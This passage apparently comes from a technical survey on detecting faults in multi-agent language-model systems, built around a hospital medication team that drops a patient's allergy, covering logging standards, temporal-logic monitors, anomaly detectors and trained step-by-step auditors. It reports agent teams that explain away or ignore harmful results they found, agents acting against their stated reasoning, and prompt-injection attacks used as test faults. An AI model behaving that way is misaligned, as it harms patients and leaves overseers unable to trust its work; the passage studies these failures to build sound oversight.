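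Han adds two principles for reading the evidence. First, a missing record doesn't prove that something was absent. If nobody logged the Planner's input, the trace can't show that the allergy was missing from it. Second, a record is evidence only about the operation it belongs to. A list of installed tools, for example, doesn't prove that the Checker could use the interaction database in this run, and a pharmacy receipt counts only if it matches the agent, the order and the submission in question. If records contradict each other or come from the wrong source, the result is "measurement invalid", which means that there is a problem with the logging and that the rule has not been judged.

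### Why a deletion cannot reverse a verdict

Deleting a record removes a restriction on what might have happened. Every run consistent with the full evidence E is also consistent with the smaller evidence E′, and E′ may also allow runs that E ruled out. In symbols, W(E) ⊆ W(E′).

If the verdict on the smaller evidence is "supported", every run in W(E′) breaks the rule. W(E′) contains every run in W(E), and W(E) has at least one run because the records passed the consistency check, so the verdict on the full evidence is also "supported". The same argument works for "ruled out". Deleting evidence can therefore change either verdict to "unknown", but never to its opposite.

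This also means that some records aren't needed for a verdict. If the Planner's input and the allergy field are enough to reach one, deleting the Orderer's messages must not change it. Han uses both results to test whether a diagnoser, human or machine, is reasoning properly from the evidence.

The guarantee covers deletions only if the remaining records are unaltered and are not presented as more complete than they are. A log that cuts long inputs without marking the cut violates this condition. For example, if the allergy is in the last line of the Planner's input and the logging software drops that line, a monitor will report a routing violation that never happened. The logging software therefore needs to mark every record it shortens.

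### Testing the contracts

An experimenter has to know what went wrong to test a diagnosis. To establish this, Han saved each run up to the step where a rule applies, then continued it from there in three ways: unchanged, with the rule broken, and with the rule restored. Rerunning the team from the start with the rule broken isn't enough, because the models may write different messages, which could also change the outcome.

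Each team had three agents with reports, an aggregator that combined the reports into a decision, and a submitter that acted on it. All ran on a DeepSeek Flash model. Running 72 test cases on four agent frameworks produced 288 broken runs, 72 for each kind of rule.

The answer was still correct in 43 of the 72 runs in which the team broke the rule on admitting evidence. In one of them, two independent reports supported the answer BETA with a weight of two each, while two copies of a single news story supported DELTA with a weight of three each. The admission step should have counted the story once, but it counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead by six to four. The aggregator detected the duplication and still answered BETA, so an investigation of only wrong answers would miss this run.

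The 43 was too low because each answer was limited to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When Han raised the limit, 58 of the 72 runs gave the correct answer. In a separate resource-allocation task, 28 of 137 broken runs still found the best allocation. In the main experiment, no run with broken routing, state or action rules succeeded, but those breaks made the correct answer impossible to reach. The results show that a correct answer can hide a broken rule, but not how often this happens in real systems.

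#### What a language model could detect

Han then asked a language model, with a generic prompt that described the four kinds of rule, to find the violation in each broken run. The model identified 76 of the 288 violations (26%) from public outputs alone, almost all of them action failures, where the rejected action was visible. It identified 182 (63%) with internal records. Those records allowed it to find all the routing violations, the category that includes the dropped allergy, when it had found almost none from public outputs. It still missed most violations of the admission and state rules.

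The generic prompt also made the model overconfident. In another test, Han removed decisive records from some of the evidence, so the correct verdict was "unknown", but the model gave a firm verdict in 576 of 768 such cases. It reversed its verdict in 138 of 1,152 comparisons between fuller and reduced evidence, and changed it in 125 of 384 cases where Han had deleted only irrelevant records. When it had all the relevant records, it made no mistakes about whether there was a violation. A monitor like this could therefore do well in a demonstration with complete logs, then diagnose faults without enough evidence in a hospital where some logs are missing.

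Prompts that spelled out the contracts mostly prevented this. The model gave an unjustified firm verdict in 53 of 533 cases with the contracts alone, and in 8 of 435 when five worked examples were added. Neither prompt led to any reversals. These totals are smaller because only 78% of outputs were valid with the contracts alone and 67% with the examples. The invalid outputs were concentrated in cases where the correct verdict was "supported", which are the ones a monitor most needs to report. Han had allowed these prompts 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, against 65,536 for the generic one, which may explain part of the problem. By the criteria Han set in advance, the result is inconclusive.

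#### Other people's systems

A narrow form of the contracts also worked on rules in MetaGPT, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Co-STORM, three systems that other people had built. The language model's behaviour generalised less well. With the contracts in its prompt, the model kept its verdict in all 287 valid cases where Han deleted irrelevant records in the main experiment, but in only 13 of 28 on Co-STORM. It still answered "unknown" in all 28 Co-STORM cases where the decisive record was missing.

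The Co-STORM cases came from only ten tasks, which differed from those in the main experiment, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume a diagnoser that passed someone else's benchmark will reason properly about the hospital's own logs.

Han also tried the contracts on 156 traces that Chen and colleagues had released. None contained enough evidence to show a violation of any of the four rules. For 147 traces, every verdict was unknown, and the other nine had only enough evidence to rule out a narrow routing failure. So complete model inputs are a large improvement over public outputs, but they don't replace records of admission decisions, state changes and receipts.

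### What telemetry standards capture

Telemetry is the data that running software sends out about itself. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for telemetry that many monitoring products can read, and its conventions for generative AI standardize the field names. In its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the span (the record of a single operation) for a call to an agent can hold the agent's name, ID and version, the conversation ID, the model, the number of tokens and the type of any error. Tool calls have their own spans.

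The field that would settle the allergy question is optional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, and it also makes the arguments and results of tool calls optional. With the default settings, the hospital would know that the Planner sent 2,300 tokens to a particular model at 14:01 (illustrative figures), but not whether the input included the word "penicillin".

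The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and still had no official release on 21 August. By then they also covered planning, workflows and memory operations, and had a standard format for evaluation results. That format could hold the Checker's verdict, although some other component would have to produce it.

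Several things that a diagnosis needs still have no standard place or often go unrecorded:

- **Links between agents.** To join the agents' work into one trace, each agent must pass the trace's ID along with its message. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), each agent writes its own log, so anyone who wants to follow a request has to join the logs afterwards.
- **The age of information.** *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that OpenTelemetry spans don't capture how fresh an agent's memory is, or what its reasoning was based on. An outdated item that an agent reads at step 3 may cause a visible failure only at step 18.
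- **Authority.** If a doctor authorises an agent to renew a prescription every month, each renewal is a separate trace under the same authority. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that OpenTelemetry can carry an ID for such a delegation but doesn't define one, and has no way to represent one agent passing its authority to another.

A span's status is also easy to misread. "Success" usually means that the software returned a response, so an interaction lookup that timed out and returned an empty list can be marked as a success. The condition on failed lookups works only if the connector records the timeout as an error.

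The research literature has similar gaps. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logs usually cover activity within an agent well, but cover reasoning, permissions and interactions between agents less consistently. Most logging tools run inside the agent framework, so they can record which agent is doing what but miss activity outside the framework. Tools that intercept traffic at the boundary catch that activity, but must then trace it to the agent that caused it. Few systems combine both kinds of tool.

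### What recording costs

Complete inputs take up much more space than outputs because the harness usually resends the earlier conversation with every model call. If each of n steps adds k tokens to a shared conversation, the outputs total nk tokens and the repeated text in the inputs totals kn(n − 1)/2. For example, 30 steps of 1,000 tokens each produce 30,000 tokens of output and 435,000 of repeated input. Storing each message once and listing which messages each call included avoids most of the repetition. The list must also include any cuts the harness made.

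Privacy is harder to deal with. A trace with the Reader's complete input contains a second copy of the patient's record, which engineers who maintain the monitor may have no right to see. The trace can therefore cause hazard H-3, the exposure of patient data to the wrong person. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span. An engineer could then see that the Planner's call took four seconds without learning whose prescription it was.

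The hospital could also record less. Wang, Sun and colleagues suggest that researchers remove one type of record at a time to find the smallest set that still supports a given diagnosis. For the dropped allergy, that set might be the allergy field and the Planner's input. Han's proof limits the risk, since an honest omission can leave the hospital without an answer but can't make a valid verdict wrong. But the hospital must choose what to record before it knows which fault will occur. Wang, Sun and colleagues also propose recording in more detail once something looks suspicious, but in the central case nothing looks suspicious until after the Planner has received its input. It seems safer to record complete inputs from the start and delete them after a fixed period. Many telemetry systems keep only a sample of traces, which saves space but would probably discard the trace needed for the diagnosis.

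A complete trace may also be too long for anyone to use. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight developers of multi-agent systems, whose logs often ran to hundreds of exchanges. All eight found it a strain to piece together what had happened. Some also had to infer facts missing from the logs, such as whether an agent had done what it planned.

Language models have trouble with long traces too. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a model correctly identified 28% of decisive steps when given the whole trace at once, but only 17% when given it step by step. They attribute the drop to the growing prompts, which exceeded the length the model could use effectively. More compact trace formats can help, but many checks don't require reading the whole trace. A program needs only the allergy field and the Planner's input to check whether the allergy reached the Planner, however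 long the trace is.

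## Detecting faults with rules, baselines and comparisons between agents

A few lines of ordinary code can check whether a patient's allergies appear in the Planner's input, and much of a monitor can work the same way. A program can check the trace against rules that engineers wrote beforehand, measure how far a run strays from earlier clean runs, or compare the information the agents appear to be working from and treat disagreement as a warning. These methods are fast and cost very little per run because they don't need a language model to judge each step, but most of them miss the dropped allergy.

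### Rules about the order of events

Runtime verification checks a running system's trace against a property stated in formal logic. Unlike the Alloy search by Doshi and colleagues, a runtime monitor covers only the run it observes. However, it doesn't require a model of how the agents behave, which is useful because no good model of this kind exists for language models.

The usual notation is temporal logic, in which □ means "at every point in the run", ◆ means "now or earlier" and ◇ means "now or later". The symbols ∀h mean "for every hash h", and → means "implies". The rule that the Orderer may submit only what the Checker has passed becomes

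□ ∀h ( submit(h) → ◆ pass(h) )

To apply the rule, the monitor keeps a list of passed hashes and looks up each submission in it. Suppose the Planner changes the dose after the check (times and hashes are illustrative):

| Time | Event | Hashes passed so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Checker passes order a7f | a7f | Inconclusive |
| 14:01 | Planner changes the dose, and the hash becomes c31 | a7f | Inconclusive |
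| 14:02 | Orderer submits c31 | a7f | Violated |
| 14:03 | Checker passes c31 | a7f, c31 | Violated |

The late pass doesn't satisfy the rule, which required a pass before the submission. Until 14:02 the verdict is "inconclusive" rather than "true", because the next submission could still break the rule. *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, defines the three possible verdicts (true, false and inconclusive) and gives a procedure for generating a monitor from a formula.

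### Rules about what must happen eventually

Other rules require something to happen later. Suppose the pharmacy's software must eventually confirm every order:

□ ∀h ( submit(h) → ◇ confirm(h) )

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) shows why no monitor can ever decide a rule of this form. Whatever has happened so far, every outstanding order could still be confirmed, which would satisfy the rule, or some order could remain unconfirmed forever, which would violate it. Even if an order has waited for an hour, the confirmation might arrive in the next minute, so the verdict stays inconclusive for as long as the run goes on.

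A deadline repairs the rule:

□ ∀h ( submit(h) → ◇≤2 min confirm(h) )

If the Orderer submits an order at 14:02 and no confirmation has arrived by 14:04, the run has broken the rule, and nothing later can change that. *Monitoring of real-time properties* shows how to construct monitors for timed rules like this one. Such a monitor needs its own clock, because a missing confirmation produces no event to trigger the check. The deadline also has to leave the pharmacist time to act. With a nine-minute deadline, the monitor could still detect a violation, but the pharmacist would have only one minute before dispatch.

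Most agent runs end, unlike the infinite runs studied in logic, so a monitor can also check "eventually" rules at the end of the run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) does this, though it checks most of its other rules before each tool call. *MENTOR* (2026) blocks the call that closes the task while any obligation is still open. Waiting until the end works for a missing note in the patient's file, but if a drug leaves the pharmacy after ten minutes, the rule needs a deadline because the final check could come too late.

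Basic temporal logic also can't express rules that depend on counting, such as "No more than 5% of database lookups may fail in any hour." This rule limits a rate over a moving window, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that such rules need a richer language with arithmetic.

### What rules need from the trace

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test that uses planted text to try to trick agents into harmful actions. Each rule had the same form as the Orderer's, requiring an approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. At least one rule fired in 70% of the runs where the trick had worked. In 52%, a rule fired before the last harmful call, typically one tool call ahead. But the rules also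 fired in 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29%), which is far too often for a monitor that blocks actions.

The problem came from AgentDojo rather than the logic. AgentDojo gives the agent a single message from the user and then lets it work alone, so no run could contain an approval. Every transfer therefore looked unapproved, and a plain list of risky tools would have worked equally well. Kekatos and colleagues found approvals in τ-bench, a collection of runs in which agents must ask the user before changing anything. Just over half of its 1,980 runs contained explicit permission before the change.

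A narrower rule for the AgentDojo banking tasks fired only when money was going to someone who had never appeared in the account's records. It cut false alarms on ordinary runs from 44% to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 runs, but the rule also reduced false alarms across a pool of 700 runs from many models.

The code that turns tool calls into events can also be wrong. The first version by Kekatos and colleagues treated "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, so it mistook unrelated Slack tools for approvals. Free text is even harder to interpret. In MENTOR, a fixed program checks the rules, but a language model first has to label tasks and tool results written in ordinary language. If the model mislabels a doctor's note that mentions an allergy, a rule about that allergy could be misapplied.

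The order-after-check rule can't catch the dropped allergy. Neither can Elkoussy and Perez's rule that every name and number in an agent's final answer must appear in some tool result. Their rule would expose an invented lab value, but a dropped allergy leaves nothing in the summary to look up. Catching it requires a check that each allergy in the record appears in the summary or the Planner's input, and somebody has to think of that omission before it happens.

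### Departures from normal behaviour

Anomaly detection can catch faults that nobody anticipated. The monitor learns what clean runs look like and raises an alarm when a run differs too much from them. Useful signals include how long each step takes, how often an agent repeats itself, how long its outputs are, and which agents send messages to which. For example, if a Reader normally takes five seconds but suddenly takes 90, it may be stuck on a failing database. A message that goes straight from the Planner to the Orderer has skipped the Checker.

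The simplest baseline method sets a limit for each signal, such as the value that only 1% of clean runs exceed. Each added signal increases the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent signals at 1% each, the monitor raises at least one false alarm in about 18% of clean runs (1 − 0.99²⁰).

#### LumiMAS

One way around this is to feed all the signals into a single model. *LumiMAS*, a system that Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026, uses three layers. A logging layer records each agent's start and finish, its model calls and its tool calls. A detection layer determines whether the run is abnormal. If it is, an explanation layer of language-model agents identifies the type of fault and the agent where it began.

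The detection layer consists of autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on clean runs reconstructs familiar behaviour well and unfamiliar behaviour badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. One autoencoder receives performance figures for each agent, such as duration and number of tokens. Another receives the agents' text, converted into numbers that represent its meaning. A combined version uses what both have learned.

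Solomon and colleagues recorded more than 2,000 clean runs of each application, then tested the detectors on 100 clean and 100 faulty runs. They covered five types of failure. Hallucination (invented facts) and bias come from the model itself. The other three are attacks that put malicious instructions in the user's request, malicious instructions on a web page, or false documents in the agents' database. Each cell below gives the share of faulty runs detected, followed by the false alarm rate, for agents running on GPT-4o mini.

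| Failure | Performance figures | Text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 64% / 13% | 63% / 20% | 65% / 12% |
| Bias | 63% / 46% | 67% / 44% | 65% / 33% |
| Malicious request (average of three attacks) | 83% / 40% | 87% / 23% | 84% / 24% |
| Malicious web page | 97% / 9% | 91% / 9% | 94% / 6% |
| False documents | 80% / 75% | 71% / 28% | 61% / 65% |

The malicious web page was easy to detect because it made the agents loop, which changed the timing and number of calls. False documents changed what the agents wrote but not how they worked. The combined detector failed to detect this fault, raising slightly more alarms on clean runs than on faulty ones.

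The combined detector took 0.057 seconds per decision on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest language-model judge tested. Training took a little over an hour on an ordinary processor. Training time matters because Solomon and colleagues found that the detector must be retrained when a tool is replaced, though usually not when a task is reworded.

The error rates are a bigger problem. Across all the tests, the combined detector caught 77% of faulty runs and had a false alarm rate of 27%. Half of the test runs were faulty. If only 20 in 1,000 runs at the hospital were faulty (an illustrative figure), the detector would raise about 15 correct alarms and about 260 false ones. Solomon and colleagues report that having a language model review the alarms cuts the false alarm rate by about 60%, which would still leave roughly 100 false alarms. They also chose the alarm threshold using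 labelled examples of faulty runs, and a hospital may not have such examples for the next fault it encounters.

A summary that drops an allergy looks normal because many patients have none, and the Planner, Checker and Orderer then do their usual work in the usual time. If the 200-word limit on summaries causes the omission, the same thing probably happens in the runs that the hospital took to be clean, so the detector learns to treat it as normal.

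#### ResonAct

Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues (2026), in *ResonAct*, a system from IBM, avoid training altogether and compute simple metrics as events arrive. One is the agent loop index, the share of calls that go to an agent already called in the same run:

L = repeated calls / all calls

If the Reader and the Orderer each work once while the Planner and the Checker each work four times, six of the ten calls are repeats, so L = 0.6. Other metrics include each tool's failure rate over its last 50 calls, the share of delegated tasks that come back marked as successful, and the number of steps compared with the 95th percentile of recent runs.

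A metric that crosses its limit once doesn't count as a failure. ResonAct requires the same problem to appear in r evaluation cycles in a row. If d is 1 when a cycle shows the problem and 0 when it doesn't, the signal at cycle k is

S = dₖ × dₖ₋₁ × … × dₖ₋ᵣ₊₁

With r = 3, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 triggers the signal only at the fifth cycle. Requiring three detections in a row filters out a single slow response but delays the signal. If the monitor evaluates the metrics every 30 seconds, waiting for two more cycles takes up one of the pharmacist's ten minutes (illustrative figures). The filter is also weaker than it seems, because three detections in a row may all reflect one short burst of errors, which can keep a tool's failure rate high until 50 newer calls have replaced it.

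Chintada and colleagues tested ResonAct with two small open models on sales tasks and on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. On the sales tasks, it flagged 63–69% of failed runs but also 51–54% of healthy ones. On AppWorld, it flagged every failed run, and 42% of healthy runs with one model and 73% with the other.

In the published results, 71–83% of the runs that ResonAct flagged had really failed. The 83% figure is only slightly better than flagging every run would achieve, because the published rates imply that about 78% of all runs in that case had failed. ResonAct can also send corrective guidance to the agents, but the version IBM has built into its agent platform only detects problems, using the loop index and the tool failure rates.

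The metrics describe activity, and Chintada and colleagues acknowledge that repeated calls may be legitimate. A Planner and a Checker that go through four versions of a difficult prescription may be doing what the hospital wants. But in the central case, every agent works once and reports success, so the loop index is 0 and all the delegated tasks are recorded as successful.

### Disagreement between agents

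Researchers thought of having team members detect faults by watching one another long before there were language-model agents. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, studied simulated helicopter pilots. In one mission, two attackers and a scout were supposed to fly to a waypoint, where the attackers would land and the scout would fly on. One attacker's sensor failed, so that attacker missed the waypoint and kept flying beside the scout. None of the pilots detected the problem, because each assumed that the others were following the same plan. Human observers saw it quickly, even without knowing the cause.

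Kaminka and Tambe had each pilot infer its teammates' plans from their movements and compare those plans with its own. Teammates should be carrying out the same team plan, so a difference is a sign of failure. But one movement can fit several plans. An attacker that lands may be waiting at the waypoint or obeying an order to halt, and a scout that flies forward may or may not have seen the waypoint.

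The monitoring pilot therefore has to choose an interpretation. If it picks the one with the fewest different plans, it assumes agreement wherever the observations allow, so it never raises a false alarm but can miss failures. If it picks the one with the most different plans, it misses nothing but raises false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe went through all eight combinations of pilots seeing or missing the waypoint, and in six of them the pilots ended up with different plans.

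| Who monitors | Interpretation | Disagreements found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | Most agreement | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| One attacker | Least agreement | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| All three pilots | Most agreement | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

They proved that a single monitor can't do better by choosing more cleverly based on agreement alone. If a teammate's movements look the same under two plans, the monitor observes the same thing whether or not the teammate agrees with it. Any fixed way of choosing therefore gives the same verdict in both cases, and one of those verdicts is wrong.

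Spreading the monitoring across the team can remove the problem. Kaminka and Tambe call a pilot a "key agent" for two plans if its visible behaviour differs between them. If every pair of plans has a key agent and all members watch the key agents, at least one member will detect any given disagreement, without false alarms. The proof assumes that the true plan is always among those the observer considers.

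That assumption held for pilots with a fixed library of plans, but language-model agents can do almost anything, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. However, a monitor can read much of what these agents intend, because they write it down. Agents sometimes act against their own stated reasoning, so the monitor shouldn't rely on it alone. It seems better to compare facts that the harness records, such as which patient and which version of the order each agent is working on. Comparing the original task with the one each agent received might also have exposed the ten runs in which Wang and colleagues found a manager passing on a garbled description.

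Agents can also agree and be wrong. In one of the eight combinations, all three pilots miss the waypoint and fly on together. The method correctly finds no disagreement, but the mission still fails. The medication team has the same problem after the Reader drops the allergy, because the Planner, the Checker and the Orderer all act as if the patient had none. The idea of a key agent suggests that, for each dangerous misunderstanding, at least one agent should be able to behave differently, such as a second reader with its own access to the record.

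### Whether agents check one another

An agent that notices a problem must also act on it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both goals. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coders.

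The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 with two other models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model on its own therefore doesn't show how a team of its copies will behave.

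Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they found fewer of its harmful results. When they did find one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Wang and colleagues found similar runs, in which an agent acknowledged contrary evidence and carried on.

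To test the explanation, they compared how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, before and after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it:

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team (percentage points) | Gain left after accounting for those behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 3 |
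| One coder named as safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 | 12 |

The three behaviours account for most of the single agent's advantage and most of the safety lead's. The specification, by contrast, apparently worked by making the coders more cautious in their own modules, and it didn't lead to more testing.

Having agents review one another's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close it either. Naming one coder as lead, with the authority to change anyone's files, helped much more, although not for every model. Combining a lead with a specification worked most reliably.

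The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the remedies. A language model labelled the behaviours after being given each run's result, though it had to support its labels with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study also used only Claude models, and its tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, which is different from overlooking a hidden error. Even so, a hospital shouldn't rely on the Planner to question an odd summary when a Checker comes later. It would do better to make one agent responsible for the whole order.

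### Why agreement between copies is weak evidence

Suppose the hospital adds a second reader that runs on the same model, and both summaries list no allergies. If the two readers made mistakes independently, they would very rarely omit the same allergy, but copies of one model tend to miss the same things.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always move together. The standard formula for how many independent answers n correlated ones are worth is

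n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1 independent ones. Asking again averages out the random variation between answers, but leaves the error that the model makes on that question every time.

Using different models helps somewhat. In the same study, their errors had a correlation of 0.591, which makes thirty answers equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more wrong answers if they come from the same developer or have the same architecture. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84% of the questions right, while the best single model got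 91%. At least one model answered correctly on 98% of the questions.

These correlations come from exam-style questions, so the exact values can't be assumed to hold for reading patient records. The problem may be worse when one agent checks another's work than when they answer separately. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, among sources that are wrong equally often, a model is most easily misled by the one whose errors resemble its own. If so, a Checker built on the same model as the Reader would be especially likely to accept the Reader's mistakes.

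Disagreement between copies is still worth an alarm, since at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement is much less informative, but the hospital can make it more informative by varying what the readers depend on. Adding a second reader built on another developer's model would help a little. A short program that copies the allergy field directly from the record would probably help more, because copying involves no judgment about whether an allergy is important.

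## Using a language model to judge each step as it happens

Rules, baselines and comparisons require someone to decide beforehand what to check. A language model can read a run as text, so it may detect that the Reader's summary contradicts the patient's record even if nobody wrote a rule about allergies. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach online auditing. After every step, a model reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that names a step and an agent.

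### The decisive error

The alarm should name the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction could have turned the failed run into a success. Zhang and colleagues write a run as a sequence of steps t₀, t₁, and so on, and let Ω be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. For a failed run, the decisive step D is

D = min { k : Ω(t₀, …, tₖ₋₁, c, r) = 1 for some c and r }

where c is a correct replacement for step k and r is a continuation that the system could produce after it. In the central case, let t₀ be the doctor's request and t₁ the Reader's summary. With the allergy in the summary, the Planner could have chosen doxycycline, so D = 1. A lucky choice of doxycycline at t₂ would also have saved the run, but the formula takes the earliest such step.

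Taken literally, the formula attributes failures to too many steps. For example, the Planner may ignore the allergy even though the Reader's summary is complete. If the Reader wrote another complete summary, the Planner might use the allergy information, because language models' outputs vary between attempts. The formula would then attribute the failure to the Reader, even though its original summary was complete. The labelling procedure avoids this by also requiring the step to contain a real error.

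After step k, an online monitor has only steps t₀ to tₖ to work from. It outputs "continue" or "alarm", and an alarm may identify any step up to k as the source of the fault. The monitor must first decide whether anything has gone wrong, whereas diagnosis of a run that has already failed only has to find where it went wrong.

### How AgentForesight learned the task

The data are 2,272 runs, 1,158 clean and 1,114 failed, in which agents running on GPT-5.4 mini did coding, maths and open-ended tasks such as web research. A run counted as clean only if its answer was correct, no tool calls failed, and GPT-5.4 judged every step consistent with its goal. A correct answer alone wasn't enough, because a later agent may have repaired a mistake that the monitor should learn to flag.

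Many of the failures are artificial. Zhang and colleagues corrupted one step of a clean run and kept the run if it then failed, so they already knew which step was decisive. In one example, a tool reports that all tests passed, and the testing agent then claims that the program has a bug. They made all 247 coding failures and 333 of the 397 maths failures this way. Of the 470 open-ended failures, 322 happened naturally, and they used GPT-5.4 to find the error in those.

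AgentForesight itself is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trained in two stages. The first uses pairs of prefixes, where a prefix is a run up to some step. One prefix stops just before the decisive error and calls for "continue". The other includes the error and calls for an alarm. Since the two texts differ by a single step, the model has to learn what that step changes. It writes several answers to each prefix, and training makes the right ones more likely than the wrong ones by minimising

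−log σ( β [ log(p(right) / p₀(right)) − log(p(wrong) / p₀(wrong)) ] )

where p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ its probability under the original model, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and β a constant, here 0.1.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers each prompt eight times, and training makes answers that score above the average of the eight more likely. A correct "continue" scores 1, and a false alarm or a missed error scores −1. The score for a correct alarm is a weighted sum of a score for the agent and a score for the step. The step score is exp(−(k − D)² / 2s²), which is 1 for the exact step and falls with distance from it at a rate set by s.

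### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested the monitors on 169 clean and 163 failed runs that they had kept out of training. Their main measure is exact-step F1, given here on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where recall R is the share of failed runs in which the monitor identifies the exact decisive step, and precision P is the share of all its alarms that identify that step.

| Monitor | Exact-step F1 | False alarm rate | Exact step named in failed runs | Seconds per call |
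|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 66.4 | 2.4% | 59.5% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.6 | 43.2% | 54.0% | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.7 | 59.8% | 47.2% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.7 | 67.9% | 38.0% | 12.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.4 | 85.8% | 38.0% | 3.6 |

AgentForesight found the right step in 97 failed runs, only slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 88. Its big advantage is that it rarely interrupts a clean run, and this depends heavily on the training method. When the same small model was trained to copy correct answers from the same data, its F1 was 61.0, not far behind AgentForesight's, but it raised false alarms in 37.9% of clean runs.

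AgentForesight's score also varied widely between tasks. It scored 77.4 on maths and 78.9 on coding but only 48.7 on open-ended tasks, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 41.8. Open-ended tasks may be harder, but they are also the ones whose errors are mostly natural, and an artificial error that contradicts the line above it is probably easier to spot. The errors in a hospital's system would be natural, so 48.7 is the better guide to what it could expect. All these figures come from a single training run.

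The 2.4% false-alarm rate is probably optimistic too. It comes from four false alarms, and in three of them an agent checking a maths answer had made a mistake that it corrected one step later. The filters removed many runs with corrected mistakes like these from the clean set, but such mistakes would be common in a hospital's successful runs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested AgentForesight on failed runs from the Who&When benchmark, which it had not seen before. It identified the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. However, these percentages appear to count only runs in which a monitor raised an alarm. They match 15 correct steps out of 26 alarms for AgentForesight and 16 out of 42 for GPT-4.1. If so, AgentForesight's alarms were more reliable, but it didn't find more errors. Who&When contains no successful runs, so it can't be used to test for false alarms.

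### What the error rates mean for staff

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 runs a day and 200 of them are faulty (illustrative figures). With the error rates from the test, the two best monitors would produce:

| Per day | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs interrupted | 235 | 4,234 |
| Faulty runs with an alarm | 153 | 174 |
| Alarms that name the right step | 119 | 108 |
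| Share of alarms that concern a faulty run | 39% | 4% |

The last row follows from

share = qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

where q is the share of runs that are faulty, d the share of faulty runs that trigger an alarm, and f the false alarm rate. When q is only 2%, even a modest f swamps the correct alarms.

If a pharmacist needs five minutes for each alarm (also an illustrative figure), AgentForesight creates about 32 hours of work a day and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 367. Staff would not do 367 hours of checking to find 174 faulty orders, and would start dismissing the alarms, as they already do with ordinary prescribing software. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, and that allergy alerts were among those they most often overrode wrongly. *Identifying false-positive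 drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding becomes a habit, and clinicians then miss correct alerts too.

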